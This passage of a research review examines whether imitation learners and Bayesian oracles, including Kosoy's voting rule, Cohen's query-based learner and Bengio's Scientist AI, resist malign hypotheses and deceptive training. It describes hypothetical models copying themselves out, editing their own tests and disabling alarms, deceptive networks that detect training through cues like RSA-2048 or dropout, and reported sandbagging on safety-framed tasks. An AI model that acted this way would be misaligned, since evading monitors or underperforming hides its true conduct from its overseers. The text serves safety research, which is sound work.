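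Kosoy's proposed repair uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework she has helped to develop. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every possible observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might say that the team never approves a training method that failed the team's own tests, without predicting which tests the team will choose. The real team could fit this description exactly even if none of the system's hypotheses were a complete model of it. The system prepares for the worst case wherever the hypothesis leaves something open.

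Kosoy expects such hypotheses to cover whatever parts of reality the system has the computing power to model. In 2021 she had only "some notion" of how to apply them to repeated imitation, and Christiano was fairly uncertain whether the approach would work. The approach would probably also require more queries, because a partial model is most likely to leave the hardest parts of a research decision unspecified.

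Giving up the list of weighted hypotheses isn't enough to avoid the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that if a mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that with this assumption alone, a learner that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Their algorithm works when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, so the developer still has to know something about the mentor in advance.

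### When a machine takes the same action

Theorems 4 and 5 assume fairness, and this assumption fails if people treat a machine's decisions differently from a person's. Suppose a senior researcher wrongly approves a dangerous training run 1% of the time, and colleagues catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. A dangerous run then goes ahead 0.1% of the time. A learner that imitates the researcher perfectly makes the same mistake as often, but if the colleagues trust the software and catch only half of its mistakes, dangerous runs go ahead 0.5% of the time.

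Cohen and colleagues doubt that imitation would achieve much in a world that responds differently to the same action depending on whether a person or the learner takes it. The developer can reduce this difference by having colleagues review the learner's decisions exactly as they would review a person's, though this takes up some of the time the learner was supposed to save.

The demonstrator must also be fair, which means replying the same way whether a person or the learner took the earlier steps. A researcher who has run 39 steps of an experiment will remember why step 12 looked odd. If the learner ran those steps and first queries the researcher at step 40, the researcher has to work this out from a log and may give a worse answer. The theorems compare the learner with a researcher who did all the work. To keep that comparison valid, the developer might have to give the researcher a day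 to read the log before each reply.

Kosoy pointed out that a person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. Another comment in the same discussion describes malign hypotheses that attack through the physical side effects of running them, such as the computer's electrical activity. The learner's rules restrict only its choice of actions, so they don't prevent these attacks. The comment suggests homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This would make it much harder for agents inside a hypothesis to control what the hardware physically does, but every calculation would take far longer.

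Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider such side effects unlikely. Engineers work hard to make computers behave as specified, so an agent that arose inside a predictor would never have seen its calculations affect anything outside. The simplest model of its situation would omit such effects, and it would have no reason to look for them. This argument is good for agents that know only the predictor's calculations, but weaker for simulators who study our whole world and could work out how the computer is built.

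### Waiting for a reply

In the mathematical models, the world doesn't change while the human answers a query. Kosoy lists a separate assumption for her voting rule, that a query can't make safe behaviour unsafe, and says that people should question it.

Suppose a system monitors a powerful model during training and sees signs that the model is copying itself to an outside server. The system's hypotheses give different predictions about whether the team would shut the model down, so it sends a query to the researcher on call. The researcher replies after 20 minutes, but the copying took five. The developer could have the system pause the model during every query. That is sensible when a pause is harmless, but the model might be defending the company's network against an attack.

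Christiano asked whether many aligned systems might all stall at once. Suppose 10,000 monitoring systems each send a query on 0.1% of their decisions. If the queries are unrelated, people receive about ten per round of decisions. If a new kind of model confuses all the systems at once, people receive 10,000 queries, and a team that can answer 20 an hour needs about three weeks of nonstop work to clear them. Meanwhile, AI systems that never ask for help would keep working.

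Kosoy replied that developers could leave this problem to an AI. They would start with a single AI project to research how to organise the world, and she expected it to find a better solution than people could. This is a reasonable way to begin, because a lone research project can usually wait for an answer. The plan does not help if other companies have already deployed thousands of such systems.

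Malign hypotheses could also exploit the delay. One with enough weight can trigger a query by disagreeing, so the agents inside it can choose when the system stops. They would lose their influence as soon as the human replied, but if they needed only a 20-minute delay, they would have succeeded without getting a false answer past the human.

### Many safe steps

If each step has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1,000 steps in a row have only a 37% chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and compare the result with the same product for the mentor. They require the gap to approach zero over the whole run, because a per-step average could look excellent even if the total risk was intolerable.

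Steps that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. Suppose a model under test asks for three permissions, and a predictor using Kosoy's voting rule must predict whether the team would grant each one. Three harmless hypotheses each have a third of the weight, and the ceiling on malign weight is 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Download software | Edit its own test scripts | Switch off a noisy alarm |
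|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Result of the vote** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

"Yes" leads by a third of the weight each time, so the predictor grants all three permissions without asking. The model can now install a program, change the tests that would detect it, and work without setting off the alarm. No single hypothesis would have allowed all three, because each would have refused one.

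The imitation learner does better here. If all three hypotheses are in its top set, the lowest probability they assign to granting each permission is zero, so it can't grant any of the permissions without a query.

Kosoy's suggested repair is to assume that every dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because "approve everything" is a dangerous strategy with a very short description. The assumption is more plausible for strategies that also match the human's past decisions, since a few past refusals would rule out the crudest ones.

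### As safe as the demonstrator

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantee for the imitation learner only compares it with the demonstrator. If a research team wrongly approves 2% of the dangerous methods it reviews, a perfect imitation will do the same. The team might review one dangerous method a year, while the imitation works fast enough to review 50, which gives it about a 64% chance of approving at least one in that year. A second opinion from another copy would help with careless mistakes, but both copies would have the same blind spots.

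The theorems also treat the demonstrator's policy as fixed, although the learner's actions can affect the demonstrator. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined a learner with ten billion equally weighted models, of which only one is true. With α at 1/10,000, the top set can hold 10,000 models, so the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. The other models imitate the demonstrator perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted, and then all choose the action that kills the demonstrator. Later queries get no response, so the learner eliminates every model that predicted one and ends up correctly predicting a demonstrator who does nothing.

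Cohen again replied that setting α low enough would make the learner query the person before the attack, while the person could still answer.

When a developer asks "is this training method safe?", there may be no available demonstrator who knows. If the learner's models disagree about what a researcher would say, the learner queries the researcher, who says "I don't know", and the developer still has no answer. If the models agree that the researcher would say "probably", the learner says "probably" without asking anyone. The models' agreement is evidence only about the researcher's opinion. A team with a year and a large budget might find out, but a single query could then take a year to answer.

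### Getting more than one person's work

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the same discussion that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates. If some other method can produce superhuman AI, companies will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation. An oracle restricted to what today's researchers could do might be safe but have little influence on how companies build the most capable systems.

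Imitation can still multiply a person's work. A copy of a researcher could run faster than the original, and a thousand copies could work in parallel. Developers could also repeat the process, which is called iterated distillation and amplification. A researcher with a team of copies does better work than a researcher alone, so developers train a new learner to imitate the assisted researcher, then give the researcher copies of that learner, and so on.

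Shimi worried that the imitation would drift a little further from the original with each round. Kosoy answered that repeated rounds amount to one longer run of imitation, so the developer only has to make the learner more cautious, which has a limited downside. She acknowledged that after enough rounds the assisted researcher would be too complex to model exactly, so realizability would fail even if it had held at first. She also warned that a forecast of people working over many years could include text written by a future hostile AI. Parallel copies avoid this risk, but only for work that people can divide up.

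Cohen thought that the bounds for successive rounds should chain together, "but they would definitely grow". For example, if 1,000 copies contribute to one answer and each may raise the probability of a catastrophe by 1% of its value, together they could make it about 21,000 times as likely. If each copy may raise it by only 0.1%, the combined factor is about 2.7. Christiano had pointed out that the allowed increase per copy may have to shrink to about one divided by the number of copies. He also expected the number of human queries to rise at least in inverse proportion to the allowed increase, so going from 1% to 0.1% would require at least ten times as many queries.

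Better bounds would not address another commenter's more basic doubt. The commenter thought the result looked fine for repeated rounds, but that building on imitations of people probably wouldn't work because "humans have bad safety properties".

An agent can outperform its mentor if the mentor meets stronger conditions. As Plaut and colleagues note, Kosoy's 2019 agent can approach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Cohen asked Kosoy what would happen if the mentor had a one-in-a-billion chance of entering a trap. She agreed that the result as stated would then put no limit on the agent's own chance of entering one, but she thought the proof could easily be extended to mentors who are very rarely unsafe. She said she needed stronger assumptions because her agents are meant to perform nearly optimally,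 while Cohen's learner is only meant to imitate. Her 2019 agent also needs a reward that measures how good each decision was. Developers lack such a reward when the decision is a verdict on a training method.

### Advice from a slightly smarter system

In 2025 Wyeth proposed a plan called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation, which he hoped would take imitation beyond human ability. It has five steps:

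1. Start with a trusted person, the principal.
2. Train an AI advisor that is slightly smarter than the principal.
3. Give the principal strict rules about which advice to use, so that on average the advice can't do harm.
4. Record what the principal and advisor do together, and train an imitation learner on the record.
5. Repeat the process with this learner as the new principal.

Nobody has yet worked out the rules for the third step, but Wyeth illustrated the step with a gamble. The principal can take $6, or draw one of ten puzzles at random and win $10 if its solution has a certain property. The solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If the advisor supplies solutions to seven of the puzzles and all seven have the property, the gamble is worth at least $7 on average, so the principal should accept it.

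If the advisor supplies only five winning solutions, the gamble might be worth just $5, because the advisor could have solved the other five, seen that they lose, and withheld them. But if the principal can show that the other five are also too hard for the advisor, then the advisor can't have chosen which ones to hide. With even odds on each of those five, the gamble is worth $7.50.

In a safety project, the principal might ask for a proof that the software controlling the next advisor has no security holes. At first the advisor could only prove or disprove statements that the principal chose, and an automatic checker would verify the result, so the advisor's only choice would be whether to succeed or fail. Wyeth still put the chance of a catastrophic failure at around 25%, even if people did everything right. He later doubted that the plan was workable. The $7.50 argument depends on showing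 that some problem is beyond a language model, which is very hard to show because the model can store the results of an enormous amount of calculation during training.

The fourth step relies on imitation being safe, for which Wyeth cites Cohen and Hutter. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept its extinction. An AI that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. A critic replied that nobody has data on what a person would do after suddenly acquiring so much power. A million fast copies of one researcher might be in roughly that position.

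### Imitating someone who is still learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Wyeth's imitation step would lose an essential part of human ability. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the full argument. In his example, a neural network watches a game-playing program improve over a million rounds of practice, and developers then freeze the network and let it play. To keep improving as the program did, the network would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the program's weights without changing its own. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. He accepts that an ideal learner with every program on its list could do it, so his objection applies to systems that people could build and does not challenge the theorems.

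He thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, which is already in its training data. He doubts that it can imitate learning well enough to predict someone who spends years building a new field. As a test, he imagines training a model on text with no linear algebra, then giving it a linear algebra textbook without changing its weights. He predicts that it would fail to build on what the book teaches.

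One commenter replied that a model could write explanations for itself and use them later. Byrnes answered that a model that can't follow the textbook won't follow its own notes either, because it reads both with the same unchanged weights. The commenter also suggested that AI research may not require much learning of this kind, since anyone who knows the existing fields can find plenty of improvements. That may also be true of some safety work, such as testing known monitoring methods on a new model. It seems less likely to be true of determining whether an entirely new training method is safe.

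Wyeth agreed that current imitation is not faithful enough for his plan, but he expects that somebody will have to solve long-term learning before AI reaches human level, and that the solution will work for imitation too. Byrnes objected that a system that learned to imitate and then kept learning in some other way would no longer be a pure imitator. If it learned Pac-Man from players who were kind to the ghosts and then practised to raise its score, it would soon stop being kind. Cohen and colleagues had similarly concluded that a Bayesian model of human behaviour does not reliably restrain reward-seeking agents.

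Wyeth answered that he meant a system whose only training objective would be to match a human, and which would go on learning because humans do. Byrnes asked him about AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. He wanted to know whether an imitator that had watched AlphaZero reach grandmaster strength could continue to a level far beyond any human. Wyeth thought that a future imitation learner could, but that it would have to play about as many practice games as AlphaZero. A research team learns from experiments as AlphaZero learns from practice games, so accurately forecasting a month of research might require doing much of that month's laboratory work.

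Byrnes also asked why anyone with such a good imitation would need advisors, when they could run a million copies at 100 times human speed. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, the equivalent of ten years at that speed. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do.

Byrnes believes that a person who keeps learning is far outside the hypotheses a practical system can represent. If that is right, a forecast of the team's report after a month of research on monitoring might contain only what the team could have written on the first day. If every hypothesis leaves out the same month of learning, they may all agree on the wrong report, and the system might not send a query.

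## Whether trained neural networks share the hazard or the protection

The malign-prior argument and the defences against it both describe a predictor that weighs a list of hypotheses. In practice, developers train a single neural network, usually by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its predictions. Such a network does not run every short program, so it may never run one that simulates a civilization. But it also has no list of hypotheses whose disagreement could trigger a query, so developers could lose the protection and still face some of the danger.

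### Priors with a time limit

The universal prior lets a program run long enough for life to evolve. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* preferred a bounded version that gives equal weight to every *N*-bit program that runs for at most *T* steps. Simple programs still get more weight, because a short program can be padded to *N* bits in many ways. The usual guarantee still holds, but only for programs within these limits. The predictor's total log loss exceeds that of any such program by at most about the length of the program's shortest version.

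A realistic limit on computation would exclude a simulated civilization. If simulating one brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, simulating ten billion brains for 1,000 years would take about 3 × 10³⁵ operations, or 3 billion times as many as a limit of 10²⁶ allows. But the same limit excludes a literal model of our own universe, which contains a civilization of about that size and much more. The predictor then can't use the direct hypothesis either and has to rely on shortcuts.

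The commenter was content with this, because scientists also work with approximations. A critic replied that the best shortcut might be a compact program that learns about the world from the data and could have goals of its own. The commenter doubted this, since a general learner that finds and runs another program is hardly ever the shortest way to write that program. However, a learner doesn't have to contain its knowledge from the start. If a learning program takes 10,000 bits and a program with the relevant facts built in takes a million, the learner has more weight until its extra mistakes add up to a penalty of 990,000 bits. A search for fast, short predictors could therefore favour learners, and the error guarantee does not rule out learners with goals.

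The speed prior penalises long running times gradually instead of setting a fixed limit. Simulators have to run our world inside theirs, but even if this makes their program take 1,000 times as long as a literal simulation of our world, its 30-bit lead over the literal simulation shrinks by only 10 bits. A good shortcut would probably outweigh both programs, because one that ran 10²⁰ times faster than the literal simulation could be 66 bits longer and still have the same weight.

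A time limit does not stop a predictor from reasoning about simulators without running them. In Matolcsi's story about aliens, the oracle gives a false answer because it concludes it is probably in a simulation. A trained network might reach that conclusion too, although Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. Another commenter expected the first superintelligent systems to reason by rules of thumb, as people do, and to reject such arguments on common-sense grounds. This is plausible for a network that learned from human writing, but nobody has shown that it would remain true as the network became more capable.

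### A simulated civilization or a learned goal

Training could also produce a malign predictor without any simulators. A network might contain a computation that pursues a goal and gives accurate answers as a means to that goal. Researchers call such a computation a mesa-optimizer. Like a malign simulation hypothesis, it could answer thousands of questions correctly and then give a false answer about a training method. But its goal would have come from training on Earth rather than from simulators in another universe.

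Different evidence bears on the two dangers. The argument for simulation capture depends on program lengths, running times and the chance that distant civilizations would want to interfere. Experiments on trained models provide little evidence about any of these, but they can reveal learned goals. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that models deceive, act to preserve themselves, and detect tests and adjust to them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that on matched coding tasks its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items framed as safety research and about 16% of those framed as capabilities research. This finding concerns learned behaviour and is not evidence of simulation capture.

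If a model gave misleading answers only about the most important decisions, researchers could not tell from that pattern alone whether simulators or a learned goal had caused it. They would have to find out how the model reached its answers, for instance whether it treated its data as the work of simulators.

The imitation learner queries the demonstrator whenever the models in its top set make different predictions, whether the difference comes from simulators, a learned goal or an ordinary mistake. This protection would therefore be valuable against both simulators and learned goals if developers could reproduce it in a neural network.

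### One network instead of a list

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger accused Cohen of assuming the problem away by treating a trained network as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the accusation after another researcher explained that the Bayesian calculation stood for the training process, which selects among models. He still objected that real training doesn't select models this way.

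Gradient descent is a local search, which starts from one network and improves it in small steps. Hubinger compared the result to a predictor that uses only its highest-ranked hypothesis. If the easiest network to find that performs well is malign, the existence of a correct one elsewhere doesn't help, because training never uses it. He expected developers to keep using local search however much computing power they had, since it uses that power more efficiently than a search over all models.

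Kosoy suggested several ways to recover something like a list:

- Train many networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree.
- Use a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical model of very wide networks that attaches a level of confidence to each prediction.
- For each prediction, train another network to give the opposite answer, and compare how long the training takes or how large the network's internal numbers become.

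The last method would suit a safety verdict. If a network that outputs "no" can fit all the data almost as easily as one that outputs "yes", the data probably don't settle the question, and the oracle should refer it to a person.

Hubinger doubted that networks from the same training process would differ enough. He pointed to evidence that large networks vary little from one training run to the next, and that the variation shrinks as they grow. Suppose each of ten networks wrongly approves a dangerous method 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten are wrong together once in 10 billion cases. But if a shared flaw causes half of each network's errors, all ten are wrong together about 5% of the time, and training another hundred would not help.

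Another commenter worried that networks might inherit the same oddities from their shared design, and that perhaps none of them would represent the demonstrator correctly. The commenter would still feel safer with several networks than with one. Cohen agreed that the networks' errors could be correlated and said that he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning. A top set protects the questioner because it probably includes the true model, but there is no such assurance for a group of trained networks.

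Even if developers could find the right hypotheses, running them all might take too much compute. Christiano warned that Kosoy's voting rule would need about ε/δ times as much compute per answer as running a single hypothesis, the same ratio that appears in her limit on queries. A 10-bit malign lead would multiply the compute for each answer by about 1,000, and a 30-bit lead by about a billion.

Kosoy replied that a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm, even though it models both its own world and the one it is attacking. A good predictor might compare hypotheses just as efficiently, and it would not need to find all of them as long as it found the true one. She hoped to show that a predictor which finds a malign hypothesis also finds the hypotheses that the malign one represents, but she had no proof. Christiano answered that the malign hypothesis has an easier task, because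 it only has to handle a short list, and that nobody knew how to write such an algorithm.

Cohen thought a capable network would have to compare hypotheses internally, as a person does when they wonder which of two things a speaker meant and ask a question to find out. Hubinger agreed that training could produce a network able to do science, even though gradient descent can't do science itself. But the comparison would take place inside a network that training had shaped in unknown ways. A malign network might recognise the correct answer and still give another.

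### Training a network to abstain

Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognise when it should decline to answer. The developer would generate many artificial worlds, in which the true probabilities are known, and reward the network as follows:

reward = 1 − (1 − δ) × the largest value of (*p* + ε)/(*q* + ε)

Here *p* is the probability the network assigns to an outcome and *q* is the true probability. The developer chooses the small numbers δ and ε, which are separate from the floor and ceiling in her voting rule. Declining to answer earns zero.

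With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, a perfect forecast scores 0.1. A forecast that gives 50% to an outcome with a true probability of 1% scores about −22. If this is the only mistake the network might make, it should answer only when the chance of making it is below about 0.45%. Kosoy said this formula was probably not quite right, but that something similar might work.

She argued that a network able to lie well should also be able to abstain well. A malign network already represents that its prediction is false and that other answers fit the data, which is the information it needs to abstain. A training method powerful enough to find the malign network should then be able to find an honest one that uses the same information.

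Hubinger replied that the honest network might still be harder to find. He compared two planners that differ only in their goals. The honest planner aims directly at the task, so it must contain a full description of what the developers want. The deceptive planner performs well in training only to avoid being changed, so it can have almost any simple goal. If the first goal takes 10,000 bits to describe and the second takes 100, the deceptive planner is 9,900 bits shorter. Kosoy answered that her reward was not complicated, and that this deception works only if the network can tell training from real use.

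Hubinger thought that any competitive system could tell whether it was still in training, because text from the internet reveals the year and recent events. He gave the example of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to have factored. A deceptive model could behave well until it learned that someone had factored it, and its developers could not fake this in training.

In Kosoy's plan, the network would see only artificial worlds during training, so it would know nothing about ours that could help it plan an attack. If it ran without failure in *n* of these worlds, each time for as long as its intended use, the chance of failure in real use would be roughly 1/*n*. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take about a million full-length trials. Hubinger expected later training on real data to overwhelm whatever the network learned from the artificial worlds. He eventually agreed that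 the main difficulty was the assumption that our world resembles a draw from the artificial ones, and he seriously doubted that this would hold in practice.

A more recent study, listed among LawZero's publications, discusses another way a network might distinguish training from use, a possible "training awareness" signal that does not depend on the data. Developers sometimes use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, during training, and sometimes add a different kind of noise during use. A network that could detect which kind was present might recognise training even in a perfectly realistic simulation. Developers could remove this particular clue by using the same noise during both training and use.

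### Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe does not depend on a list of hypotheses. They argue that training pushes a network to be indistinguishable from a person, and no person has ever taken control of humanity and let it die out, so any story in which an imitator does so needs careful support at every step. They examine six such stories.

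Cohen and Hutter reply to Christiano's simulator argument much as Cohen did in 2021. They say a program could pick out important, exploitable worlds directly, without the simulators, and so should be shorter. This reply has the same weakness as the earlier one, since nobody has measured the length of either program. Cohen and Hutter add that if the simulators were the better explanation, people should also believe that a demon supplies their own experiences. Kosoy and Wyeth gave up a similar objection because an oracle's users are not in the oracle's position.

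In a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a predictor needs a part that chooses what to focus on, and this part seizes the world's resources to make the predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter answer, as they do about physical side effects, that the part would have no reason to believe its choices affect anything outside the computer. Even a complete model of the Earth would need an extra rule to describe what would happen if the part chose differently. Hudson and Treutlein likewise consider it plausible that training produces oracles that optimize only for the current prediction, but they don't know how to make this more likely.

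Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and would use it to gain control. Cohen and Hutter distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. A network might calculate which emails a person would send to get a computer built, but the computer won't be built unless something sends them.

David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal" may be simpler to learn than "achieve this goal as a person would". An imitator might then pursue the goal by the best possible means, including taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the training data pursues a goal this way, so a capable imitator would notice the difference. A model in which people act like humans in most situations and plan perfectly in a few would also be needlessly complicated.

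In Gwern Branwen's story, an imitator comes to believe that it is a character in fiction about a superintelligent AI, and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up. Even then, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows a plan for taking over the world that would work.

The last scenario comes from Hubinger and several co-authors, who described a network that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. Cohen and Hutter point out that such a network must already contain a part that imitates people accurately. During training, the deceptive part only approves the imitation, which a fixed "yes" would do equally well. Gradient descent should therefore gradually remove the deceptive part or repurpose it for something more useful. They admit that this is less certain when both parts use the same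 internal numbers.

This answer is also relevant to Hubinger's comparison of the two planners, which concerns the goal a planner is likely to have. Cohen and Hutter ask why an imitator would need a planner with its own goals at all. Their point is stronger for a network that only predicts text than for one also trained to complete long tasks.

Bengio and colleagues, also including Cohen, are less confident that imitation is safe. They warn that a model trained to predict text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, which could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. The two positions are compatible if the danger comes from those superhuman abilities, but few developers would stop at human ability.

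For an oracle, the larger problem is that Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns extinction. People often recommend unsafe designs, so a report that exempts routine status messages from monitoring would look like a human mistake, while an attempt to take over the world would stand out as a poor imitation. Cohen and Hutter's main argument therefore gives little protection against a false answer that leads people to cause the disaster themselves.

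### A guardrail based on the most cautious theory

Another approach is to use a predictor to veto dangerous actions. In their 2024 work on a Bayesian oracle, Bengio and colleagues describe a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct, though it isn't known which. If the theories' highest estimate of the chance that an action causes harm is 2%, the true chance can't be higher than 2%. A guardrail can therefore block any action for which the highest estimate is above an acceptable level.

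The members of a real committee are not equally plausible, so the guardrail uses only the top set, chosen by the same rule as in the imitation learner. If the true theory starts with a weight of 0.01, an α just below 0.0005 keeps it in the set with 95% probability. While it is in the set, the set's highest estimate is at least as high as the true theory's.

A cruder guarantee uses every theory. It multiplies each theory's current weight by its estimate of harm, takes the largest result and divides it by 0.0005 to get an upper limit on the chance of harm. If a theory with half the weight puts that chance at 0.1%, the limit is already 100%, which is useless. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer the top set, although it is harder to compute.

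Suppose a malign theory with 99% of the weight gives a 0.1% chance that a training method is dangerous, while the true theory, with 1% of the weight, gives a 90% chance. The weighted average is about 1%, which a developer might accept. The guardrail uses the most cautious estimate, 90%, and blocks the method. If the malign theory leads by 30 bits, however, the true theory has only about a billionth of the weight, and the top set might have to include up to a billion theories to contain it. Simulators can't get a dangerous method approved while the true theory is in the top set, but they could block a safe method by having any malign theory in the set predict harm.

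The slot-machine experiment shows that the limits are hard to choose even in a tiny problem. Each machine had ten yes-or-no features, and 1,024 possible rules determined how the features affected the reward. The agent made up to 25 choices in each of 10,000 games. Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed frequent explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per choice, because 25 choices at that risk carry a 93% chance of an explosion. A guardrail with α near 1 usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

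Bengio and colleagues also consider a system that learns about harm from recorded cases. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the records will show it. Both make the same predictions as long as the records are correct, so the data can't favour the theory about real harm. But with a small enough α, both probably stay in the top set until the recording first fails. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Similarly, an oracle asked for a safety verdict could predict either what is true or what people will record as true.

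To use this guardrail with neural networks, developers would have to train one network to estimate the weights and perhaps another to search for cautious theories. Bengio and colleagues list the errors of these networks as an open problem, along with the risk that an agent learns to find loopholes in the estimates. The guarantee holds for the exact top set, and they have not shown that it still holds when networks approximate that set.

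### Scientist AI and a captured posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI in February 2025 as a way to approximate Bayesian prediction with neural networks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) classes it as "safety by design" and notes that most such approaches avoid neural networks or train them very differently from usual. In June, LawZero (2025) announced that Bengio had founded it as a nonprofit to develop safe-by-design AI. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and Scientist AI's predictor would first estimate the likely consequences.

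LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) introduced the formal safety argument in July. It concerns what happens during training, before the network matches the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. Within each band, some fraction of the untrained networks would be dangerous. If *R* is the largest such fraction and training multiplies the fraction in any band by at most *C*, then

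probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

For example, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider usually require many coordinated errors.

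Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If each error has a 1% chance and the errors are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the chance could be far higher, because a network with one bad rule, such as "this chatbot's replies are safe", could make all 10,000 errors at once. If one network in a million had that rule, *R* would be at least one in a million.

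A single error may be enough to make a verdict on a training method wrong. The argument can cover harms that follow from one very large error, but its reasoning about thousands of coordinated mistakes does not help in that case. Bengio and colleagues also say that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

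Simulation capture presents a different difficulty, because the argument counts a predictor as dangerous if, according to the posterior, using it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. If simulators hold most of the posterior, a network that repeats their false verdict counts as safe, and the guardrail would rely on the same captured predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions, the kind that the simulators are supposed to exploit.

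One reply to the worry about hidden malicious agents is that a posterior can describe such an agent without being one. If the hypothesis that such an agent exists came to dominate the posterior, developers could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. The predictor would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works well for a hypothesis about a criminal tampering with a company's records, because the hypothesis predicts the damage. It works less well for simulators, who choose what their hypothesis predicts and would have it predict no damage.

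Asking for explanations seems more promising. Scientist AI has to state the hidden causes it relies on in ordinary sentences and assign each a probability, whereas a program in the universal prior comes with no description of what it represents. A developer might therefore see "simulators produced this data" among the explanations. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could encode beliefs it can't put into words, and their method for drawing out hidden knowledge is only a partial solution.

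Experiments could test some of this. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. The design does not start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining one with their method and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. This could show whether the method reduces learned deception. It would reveal much less about simulators, because they would have a strong incentive to let the new model pass.
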